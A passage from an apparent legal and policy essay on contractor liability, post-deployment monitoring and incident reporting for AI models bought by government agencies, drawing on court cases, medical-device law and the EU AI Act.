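Boyle's father and the Navy veterans may have sued companies partly because they had little hope of suing the government. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces cannot sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries they suffer in the course of military service. They may receive veterans' benefits, but if the contractor defence also protects the supplier, they may have nobody left to sue.

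The Federal Tort Claims Act also keeps the government immune from claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Some appeals courts have extended this protection to contractors. One blocked lawsuits over work that was part of combat activities under military command, even when the contractor had allegedly disobeyed the military.

The Supreme Court ended that rule in April 2026 with *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a bomb on the base and detonated it, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor had let Nayeb borrow tools he didn't need for his job and had failed to escort him off the base after his shift.

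The Court voted six to three to let Hencely's lawsuit continue. Justice Thomas wrote that the contractor defence applies when the government "has directed a contractor to do the very thing" that the lawsuit challenges. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but according to Hencely it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas also repeated that a supplier generally gets no protection for a stock model or for a feature that is not in the specifications.

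Alito argued in dissent that the trial would draw jurors into military policy, because Fluor planned to blame the Army, which had known about Nayeb's Taliban past and cleared him anyway. The parties might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. His concern would apply at least as much to an AI system that helps choose targets, because a trial could expose how the model works and how the military uses it.

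The Court did not settle how much protection a contractor has when commanders use a targeting model in combat exactly as they intended and someone is hurt. A lawsuit against the developer might then be a challenge to the military's own decision. But if the developer broke a contract term that required it to report a known fault, it would be in much the same position as Fluor.

### Three language models

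We can only predict how a court would apply these rules to an AI model. Each case below assumes that a federal agency bought the model, someone was physically injured, and state law would otherwise let the injured person sue.

**An off-the-shelf model.** The agency orders the developer's standard language model, which banks and hospitals also use. The defence would almost certainly fail, because this is very close to buying a stock helicopter by model number. The agency didn't choose the training data or review how the developer trained the model. Even if it tried the model on 500 old claims first, it would only have done roughly what Ohlin did with the earplug sample. A contract term that requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate doesn't specify a design either.

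An agency that orders a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model trained further for a particular job, can specify the training files, how people should label them, the score that sends a claim to the fast queue, and the tests the model must pass. Nobody can specify the billions of numbers inside the model in advance.

Suppose the agency tells the developer to train the model on its decisions from 2015 to 2020, and agency staff review and approve the files. Examiners in those years underrated multiple sclerosis, and the model learns to do the same. The developer could reasonably say that it built what the government ordered, unless it noticed the pattern and kept quiet. But if the fault comes from the underlying model, which misreads doctors' abbreviations, the agency probably never considered that feature. A requirement that the model sort 95% of claims correctly would not help the developer,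 because it specifies a result, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity. If the model sorts only 90% correctly, it also fails to meet the specification.

Disability files often describe suicide attempts and drug use, which a commercial model may refuse to summarise, so an agency that handles these files might ask the developer to reduce such refusals. If someone later sues because the model answered a kind of request the agency had specifically told the developer to allow, the developer has a good argument that the government directed the conduct at issue.

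The developer has a much weaker argument about side effects. Suppose the extra training also makes the model less likely to flag unclear medical evidence for an examiner. The agency asked for fewer refusals, just as the Army asked for a shorter earplug, and in both cases the company decided how to make the change. To be protected, the developer would need the agency to approve a precise list of requests the model should answer and review test results from before and after the change. The developer would also have to disclose any side effects it knew about.

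| | Did the government approve precise specifications? | Does the model conform? | What must the developer have disclosed? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | No | Nothing precise to compare it with | Disclosure alone would not be enough | No protection |
| Fine-tuned model | Perhaps, for the data, labels and thresholds | Depends on the agreed tests | Known faults, including those in the underlying model | Protection for features the agency reviewed |
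| Model with fewer refusals | Yes, if the agency listed what to allow; probably not if it only asked for "fewer refusals" | Depends on the agreed list | Known side effects of the change | Protection for the listed answers, probably not for side effects |

Since most agencies buy standard models or add-ons to office software, the defence will probably protect sellers in few civilian AI purchases. It matters more in military and intelligence work, where agencies are more likely to ask for custom behaviour and outsiders can see less.

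### Should protection depend on continuing disclosure?

The best reason to keep the defence is that governments sometimes have to choose a dangerous design. A military might want a model that answers questions about explosives that a civilian developer would block. If juries could punish developers for following the government's instructions, developers would refuse the work or charge more for it. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) gives the price argument some support. It reported, days after the Fluor decision, that defence contractors were poised to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing.

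Higher prices cost taxpayers money, but without a lawsuit, the injured person bears much of the loss. The argument is also weak when the supplier hid the danger, because the government cannot have decided to accept a risk it didn't know about.

That is the case for making the protection depend on continuing disclosure. A developer would keep the defence only if it told the agency about any serious danger within, say, 30 days of discovering it. Suppose it finds the multiple sclerosis fault on 1 March and says nothing until December. It would be protected for injuries up to 31 March, but not for injuries between then and its warning. If it warned the agency on time and the agency kept using the model, it would stay protected throughout. The government would still decide whether to use the model, but with better information.

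Limiting the rule to serious physical danger would spare agencies many trivial notices. Like the ordinary duty to warn, the rule should also cover dangers the developer had good reason to suspect, so that a developer could not keep its protection by skipping tests.

The Supreme Court rejected a stricter disclosure rule in 1988. Boyle's father wanted a supplier with a substantial part in the design to keep the defence only if it had warned the government of the risks and told it about safer alternatives. Scalia thought this would discourage companies from helping with the design, because they would risk liability for any defect they missed. This objection is weaker against a duty to pass on what a company learns after the sale, since that duty would not require it to find every defect beforehand.

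Congress could require continuing disclosure by statute, or courts could interpret the existing duty to warn the government as including it. Agencies need not wait for either, because their contracts can require developers to report serious faults throughout a system's life. A developer that hides such a fault in breach of its contract can hardly claim that the government told it to stay silent. After the Fluor decision, it would have little basis for using the defence against a failure-to-warn claim, though it might still try to use it against a claim about the original design.

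## Monitoring a system that the government operates

A developer can only disclose a fault that somebody has noticed. An examiner at the benefits agency might spot one misplaced file, but finding the pattern behind it takes regular monitoring.

### Four things to monitor

Monitoring the model's performance means checking how often it puts a claim in the right queue. Monitoring its security means looking for intruders who copy medical files or tamper with the software. Somebody may also need to watch what staff use the system for, since a manager could run old claims through it to look for people whose benefits the agency might cut. Monitoring outcomes for claimants means tracking how long they wait and whether they get sicker in the meantime.

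The developer is usually in the best position to test the model's general performance. It also has to secure any model it hosts, while the agency secures its own network and staff accounts. Responsibility for monitoring use is harder to divide. A developer that hosts the model may see a request to list every claimant who has travelled abroad, but only the agency knows whether the request is part of a lawful fraud inquiry. The agency has to do almost all the monitoring of outcomes, because the developer never learns when a claimant was paid.

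*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, divides the work in a similar way for health care. Developers track whether a product's behaviour drifts, and the organisations that adopt it monitor clinical safety and how people use it. The team also wants regular checks, because it doubts that complaints and serious accidents will reveal enough on their own. But this division assumes that the developer can see the running system, and the team accepts that data often stays locked inside separate organisations.

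### What medical-device law requires

Section 522 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device on the market. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says this surveillance is supposed to be "active, systematic, and scientifically valid", so waiting for complaints is not enough. The FDA can issue the order when it clears the device or any time after. The device must be of moderate or high risk and meet one of four conditions, such as that its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. After receiving the order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start the study. A similar order for the claims model might require the developer to find out whether the model delays people with relapsing illnesses.

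Ordering a study does not guarantee that it will be carried out. *GAO Finds Majority of Postmarket Surveillance Studies FDA Ordered for Devices* (Brennan, 2015) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. The audit found that nearly 90% of the surveillance studies the FDA had ordered over seven years were inactive. Some of these had become part of other studies, so an inactive study did not always mean that a manufacturer had ignored the order. The figure is old and doesn't show how many of the remaining studies finished on time. Outsiders can now check individual studies more easily, because the FDA updates a public database every Sunday with new information such as each study's enrolment or reporting status (FDA, *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies*).

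Articles 83 to 86 of the EU Medical Device Regulation require manufacturers to monitor each device throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risk, without waiting for an order. The monitoring plan must include indicators and threshold values, so the company has to decide in advance which results would signal a problem. For the lowest-risk devices, the company writes a report and updates it when necessary. For all others, it writes a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for the lower of the two middle risk classes and at least every year for the classes above that. This report covers whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, how many devices the company has sold and, where practicable, how often people use them. Usage figures matter because ten failures in a hundred uses are much more worrying than ten in a million. An independent certification body reviews the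 reports on implants and the highest-risk devices.

Few AI devices in the United States seem to have a comparable plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. The review relied on public FDA documents, so it may have missed unpublished plans. Still, if most makers of regulated medical AI publish no plan, the seller of an unregulated claims model probably won't write one unless a customer asks.

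### Article 72 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is modelled on the European device rules. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system must write a monitoring plan. It must also actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. If an integrator sells the claims software, the integrator owes this duty, not the developer of the model inside it.

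Much of the monitoring data has to come from the agency. The Act requires an agency to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, pass on relevant information, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for the claims model. If a sick person's file waits eight months in the wrong queue, the agency could delete the record of the mistake before any examiner discovers it.

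The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not formally postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter, but a provider has no high-risk system to monitor until the high-risk rules apply. The rules generally won't cover a system that goes on sale before they apply unless its design later changes significantly, but providers of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

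The Act does not cover AI that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's model also sorts civilian benefit claims, the Act covers that civilian use. It also covers police forces, but Article 72 does not extend to their sensitive operational data, so a provider may have to monitor a policing system without seeing the cases in which a mistake would do the most damage.

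Monitoring is also difficult because agencies rarely run exactly the same system. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act has no test of its own for when two copies count as the same. He describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrains overnight while the hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's oversight. The system's accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to doctors. In the benefits case, good results from nine agencies would be weak evidence about a tenth that had rewritten the model's instructions.

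### What 10,000 clean cases can prove

Suppose a system makes two million decisions a year. Reviewers check 10,000 of them at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting that result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

Under the statistical "rule of three," the upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean cases, that is 3 in 10,000, or 600 failures in the two million decisions the system makes each year. The true number could be zero, but reviewers can't rule out 600. To lower the bound to two failures a year, they would need about three million clean cases, which is more than the system handles in a year.

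The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the bound doubles, and as many as 1,200 failures could go undetected.

Rare groups are a bigger problem. The agency's trial on 500 old files included only two from people with multiple sclerosis. If the model misplaces a fifth of such files, there was a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that it would get both right and the trial would miss the fault. With 14 multiple sclerosis files, the agency would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Since only 1% of claimants have the disease, it would need a random sample of about 1,400 files to get 14 from people with it.

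An agency can learn a lot from a few well-chosen files if somebody thinks to check the right kind of case. It still needs random samples to find faults that nobody has thought of. The developer can help by telling the agency which kinds of case have caused trouble elsewhere.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

A model can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, because the cases it receives can change. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department warned that Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that a deployed copy is static and cannot degrade by itself, but a static model can still be less accurate on new kinds of cases.

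Dolin and colleagues distinguish three such changes. The inputs may change, as when the agency starts receiving more handwritten letters. The mix of right answers may change, as when an epidemic means that more claimants belong in the fast queue. In the third change, called concept drift, the right answer for the same file may change, for instance because doctors have adopted a new test. A computer can detect the first change by comparing new files with old ones. But checking whether the model has become less accurate requires labelled cases, which are files for which a person has worked out the right answer.

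The table shows roughly how many labeled files are needed to detect a drop in accuracy if the model used to be right 90% of the time. The figures are based on a 5% chance of a false alarm, an 80% chance of catching a real drop, and one examiner labeling 20 files a day.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled files needed from each period | Working days to label the later sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 8 |
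| 85% | 540 | 27 |
| 88% | 3,000 | 150 |
| 89% | 11,600 | 580 |

Dolin and colleagues propose that users decide beforehand how large a drop matters, then test whether the actual drop exceeds it. This takes more work, because the agency would need about 1,500 files from each period to show that a five-point drop exceeds a two-point tolerance.

An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a new medical test cuts the model's accuracy on multiple sclerosis files from 90% to 70%. Because those files make up 1% of the total, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 280,000 labelled files from each period. An agency with 40,000 claims a year would need seven years to receive that many. Checking multiple sclerosis files separately would take only about 50 from each period.

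If an agency tests a system separately on each of 100 illnesses every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the system will seem to have got worse on about five of them each month even if nothing has changed. Statistical methods can limit these false alarms, but stricter limits require more labelled cases per test. To detect slow declines, the agency can use a control chart that adds up small shortfalls over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

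Labels often arrive late, and the claims system makes this worse. Examiners decide fast-queue claims within weeks, but a seriously ill person whom the model has wrongly sent to the back of the line may wait months for a decision, so the worst mistakes show up last in the data. The agency can avoid this by drawing a random sample of claims each week and having examiners read those files immediately, whichever queue the model chose.

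Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models and exclude language models that write text. The claims model is a language model, but it picks one of three queues, so examiners can score it as they would a predictive model. If it also summarized medical records, examiners would have to judge whether each summary left out something important, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

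### Secrecy, privacy and suspicion

Developers cannot monitor an isolated network from outside, and the GSA's contract terms restrict how far developers' staff may read government data. The government also reasonably fears being watched, because a company that could read military prompts as they arrived might learn which targets officers were studying, and so might anyone who hacked the company or bribed its staff.

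That fear can make even an ordinary question risky. One reason Under Secretary Emil Michael gave in March 2026 for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk was that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology in warfighting systems during active operations. Michael later explained that he was referring to an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection.

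The district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September, the appeals court upheld a separate designation under another statute, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Whatever the final result, other developers have seen that the government can use a developer's question about how a customer uses its model as part of an argument for excluding that developer. Monitoring includes asking such questions, so contracts should specify who may ask them and through which channel.

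A developer that doesn't ask questions has to rely on what the customer chooses to report. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that the model works well, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and officers may not notice an error or may have no reason to report it.

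### OpenAI's controls at the Pentagon

OpenAI's classified deployment is the main example of a developer that says it can monitor a military customer. OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It says that its classifiers and the cloud-only deployment let it verify independently that the department respects these limits. It does not install the model on "edge" devices such as drones, where it might power an autonomous weapon. Cleared safety researchers and engineers are also involved.

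Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. Tillipman agrees that OpenAI's technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in its deal, because they could stop a forbidden use as it happens.

She also points out a conflict that OpenAI hasn't publicly resolved. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but a classifier might block a lawful use. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the department wouldn't want such uses blocked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

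Doubts grew when Biddle (2026) reported, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, on a contract document in which the department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public can't yet tell which account is right. The Intercept (2026) is still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts, so outsiders can't compare their terms.

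Even a model that rarely refuses could be monitored well, because a classifier can record a request without blocking it. The response to an alert matters more, and OpenAI doesn't explain this in its statement. An alert would achieve little if it reached only the officer who made the request, while ending the contract would be a drastic response to one suspicious prompt.

Classifiers also have limits that no contract can remove. The agreement bans "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, but a classifier can only infer intent from text. A request to summarise one person's movements might come from a spy or a rescue team. OpenAI describes its classifiers as a check on forbidden uses, so a permitted request to translate an intercepted message would pass even if the translation was badly wrong. The department would still need linguists to check a sample of translations for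 such mistakes.

### Monitoring without full access

Governments can get much of the benefit of monitoring without letting a developer watch their operations. The four methods below find different problems.

| Method | Best at finding | What the developer receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the agency keeps | Individual errors and misuse | Only what the agency shares | Somebody has to read them |
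| Aggregate statistics | Falling accuracy and uneven results | Totals and rates | Small groups disappear or become identifiable |
| Cleared outside monitor | Misuse and harm to people | Findings without the secret details | Expensive, and the monitor needs the government's cooperation |
| Tests on a duplicate system | Faults in the model itself | Full results | Cannot reproduce real cases or uses |

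For the claims model, a useful log would record the model version, the queue it assigned, the examiner's final decision and the date of each step. The agency could then trace a complaint to a particular version. But somebody has to read the log, just as somebody in the government has to check the risk scores inside Claude Gov for them to be useful.

Aggregate statistics protect privacy better but make small problems harder to see. One agency with 400 multiple sclerosis claims a year gets about 33 a month, and the model misplaces about seven of them. Agencies sometimes change published totals by small random amounts so that nobody can identify a claimant. A change of up to five would make a monthly count of seven almost meaningless but would matter little in a yearly count of 80. Ten agencies could also pool their figures and report about 67 misplaced files a month. For military systems, totals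 can be secret too, since a sudden rise in questions about one region might reveal a planned operation. Delaying the figures by six months would reduce that risk, but the system's errors would continue in the meantime.

An outside monitor with security clearances could read Claude Gov's risk scores, interview staff and examine cases in which someone came to harm, none of which the developer can do. It could then tell the developer only that, for example, the model mistranslates a certain dialect. Keeping the monitor independent would be difficult. If the department chooses the monitor, pays it and can cancel its clearances, the monitor has good reason to avoid unwelcome findings. A monitor that reports to a legislature would face less of this pressure, but it would still need the department to give it access.

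Testing a duplicate requires the least trust. The developer keeps an exact copy of the version it delivered and runs new tests on it as it learns more about the model's weaknesses. Because a deployed model does not change, a fault in the duplicate very likely exists in the original too, as long as both use the same instructions and tools. The agency can check that the two systems match by giving both the same harmless questions and comparing the answers. The developer of the claims model could have found the multiple sclerosis fault this way with a few dozen invented medical records.

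Tests on a duplicate system can't show that a manager is misusing the real one or that claimants are waiting too long, so the agency still has to read its logs and label a sample of real files. But secrecy doesn't excuse a developer from running these tests, which it can do in its own laboratory without seeing any government prompts.

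## Reporting incidents

When a developer finds a fault through its own laboratory work, or an examiner notices one in the logs, other customers benefit only if someone reports it. A rule requiring companies or agencies to do so must specify what triggers a report, who sends it and to whom, how quickly, and how much the public can see. A bad choice on one of these points can undermine the others. For example, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if only a mass-casualty event triggers it.

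### How device reporting works

A medical device manufacturer must report to the FDA when it receives information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

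The full rule, in eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024), counts user error and poor labelling as possible causes, so a company can't decline to report an incident just because a nurse pressed the wrong button. It doesn't have to report if a medically qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part, but it must keep that reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors can read it.

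Hospitals and nursing homes must also report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The manufacturer then has to investigate the cause and fill in whatever the hospital left out. If the rule covered AI systems used by government, the benefits agency would be in the hospital's position.

The manufacturer must report an event within 30 calendar days of any employee becoming aware of it. The limit drops to five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to eCFR's *in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?* A trend in the company's own data can trigger the five-day limit.

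The FDA may publish the reports after removing trade secrets and patients' details, but it generally may not name the hospital. Filing a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. Both provisions address cautious lawyers' concern that reporting any fault amounts to admitting blame.

Deadlines are shorter in the EU under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, *Reporting of serious incidents and field safety corrective actions* (2017). According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, manufacturers have two days to notify the national authority of a serious public health threat, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an event is reportable must report it anyway. The next article also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant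 rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk, a duty the American rule lacks in this form.

### Four rules that might reach AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is based largely on the device rules. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authority, including deaths, injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), lists early detection of risks among the duty's aims. The announcement gave August 2026 as the expected start date, but the 2026 amendments postponed the duty along with the other high-risk rules (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

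The amendments also changed who receives some incident reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office supervises the system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the company must then report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. An integrator that builds on someone else's model still reports to a national authority. A separate article of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

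Two American states have laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, or a catastrophe the model helped cause. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

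The fourth rule, DFARS 252.246-7003, is a clause in US defence contracts. It predates the current AI boom and deals with faulty parts, but its wording also covers deficiencies in systems and subsystems that may affect safety. Contractors must pass the clause on to relevant subcontractors, so it can bind a company the department never dealt with directly.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the public sees | Status, December 2026 |
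|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider to national authority, or to the AI Office in some cases | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | No general duty to publish reports | Applies from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
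| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a public-safety authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Large frontier developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Yearly report by the office | Signed December 2025; applies from January 2027 |
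| DFARS 252.246-7003 | Defect that may cause death, serious injury, loss of a weapon system or major property damage | Contractor to the contracting officers | 72 hours, with written details within five working days | Nothing | Binds only where the contract includes it |

Only Article 73 has a realistic chance of covering the multiple sclerosis fault. A claimant who relapses because her money came late has suffered serious harm to her health, and a system that makes people with one illness wait longer may also breach anti-discrimination law. The state laws are aimed at catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through conduct such as helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Sixteen relapses a year, spread across ten agencies, are far below that threshold.

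The defence clause might cover a model that sorts patients in a military hospital, though it's unclear whether such software counts as integral to a system. Federal civilian agencies have the deadlines in the GSA's clause, which mostly concern changes to a model, security incidents and contract breaches. Elsewhere there may be no reporting requirement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds no systematic mechanism for reporting or investigating errors by the sentencing algorithms American courts use. He rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as strong by comparison. These are one analyst's ratings, and the record of device reporting is worse than his rating suggests.

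### Late reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives these results:

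| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes reports without usable dates. About 600,000 reports, 16% of those with valid dates, were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

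More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and involved 13 devices. One of them, BD, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records after an FDA inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had held back. If so, part of the backlog was reported because an inspection worked, but BD had also held signs of reportable events for up to two years without recognising them.

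The study relied on the manufacturers' own dates and couldn't establish whether late reports had harmed anyone. In the invented figures for the claims model, a warning prevents 12 serious relapses a year, so if a report arrived six months late, six people would have a relapse they could have avoided.

The researchers want the FDA to send warning letters, follow them with enforcement, and consider publishing a list of repeat offenders. They argue that the deadline is feasible because most reports arrive on time. That seems right. An AI rule could make late filing easier to catch by rejecting any electronic report that lacks the date the company learned of the event.

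### The reports nobody could see

The device rule lets the FDA grant exemptions and accept reports quarterly or yearly. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, the FDA let makers of certain devices send periodic spreadsheets of familiar problems instead of a separate report for each event. This was sensible enough, since reviewers learn little from repeated reports of the same known fault.

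The spreadsheets didn't appear in the public database. In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. For 2016, the public database showed 84 injuries or deaths linked to surgical staplers, while the hidden files held nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public record before choosing a stapler would have greatly underestimated how often such devices misfire.

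The FDA closed its summary reporting programme that June and released millions of reports going back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. An AI regulator will also be tempted to accept summaries, because language models make some mistakes constantly and nobody wants a separate form for each. Summaries are reasonable as long as the regulator publishes the totals.

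### Faults that no single report can show

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to 943 reports filed in the system between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These counts don't show whether the two products failed more often than others, because their makers may have been unusually diligent about reporting, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use each device.

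None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices generally. Some reports were also miscategorized. The database listed two deaths, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly showed no problem, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed it as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst.

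Better form-filling would fix some of this, but many AI faults can't be identified from a single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. For any single healthy patient, the device hasn't clearly malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of illness leaves a 20% chance of health. The fault is obvious across the group, but the reporting form has no place to describe a group. Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, is just as hard to report because it isn't a single event.

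The claims model has exactly this difficulty, because one multiple sclerosis file in the slow queue looks like an ordinary error.

Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly updates from manufacturers on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. A threshold would be a firmer trigger for reporting. Before handover, the agency and the developer could agree that either must file a report if the model misplaces files for any illness at twice its overall rate, in a sample large enough to rule out chance. Crossing that threshold would give the reporting deadline a clear start date.

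### Where reports led to action

Despite their faults, device reports are the most common source of information behind the FDA's safety communications, its main way of warning people about devices already on the market, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline*.

Surgical staplers are a good example. The FDA counted more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and staples for internal use between 2011 and early 2018, including 366 deaths. It warned surgeons in March 2019, and in 2021 it moved the staplers into a stricter class that requires review before sale. Jewett's reporting probably deserves some of the credit, since it appeared the same week as the warning. But without the incident reports, neither the FDA nor Jewett would have had much data.

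Reports can also go unused. Philips accumulated thousands of them about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive, which cites an investigation by two news organisations. The FDA has since tried to make its data faster to publish and easier to use, but this doesn't help when a company hasn't filed its reports. In March 2026 the agency launched a single system for all its products that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and it planned to move device reports into the system by the end of May.

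### Can an injured person sue over a missing report?

Lawsuits might make companies report incidents if fines and warning letters don't. American medical device law makes such suits hard to bring, because Congress partly replaced liability for harm with strict approval before sale.

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had used it in a type of artery the label advised against and inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued over the catheter's design and labelling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against them, eight to one. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. A federal statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements to such devices, and Justice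 Scalia held that a jury's award of damages would amount to such a requirement. He reasoned that a jury sees the person a device hurt and not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, didn't believe that Congress had meant to take away the only remedy most injured patients had.

The ruling left room for "parallel" claims, in which state law requires the same thing as federal law. An earlier case is an obstacle to bringing such a claim over an unfiled report, even though federal law clearly requires the report. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients with bone screws in their spines accused a consultant of lying to the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that punishing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's own job. It worried that companies afraid of state juries would overwhelm the agency with paperwork.

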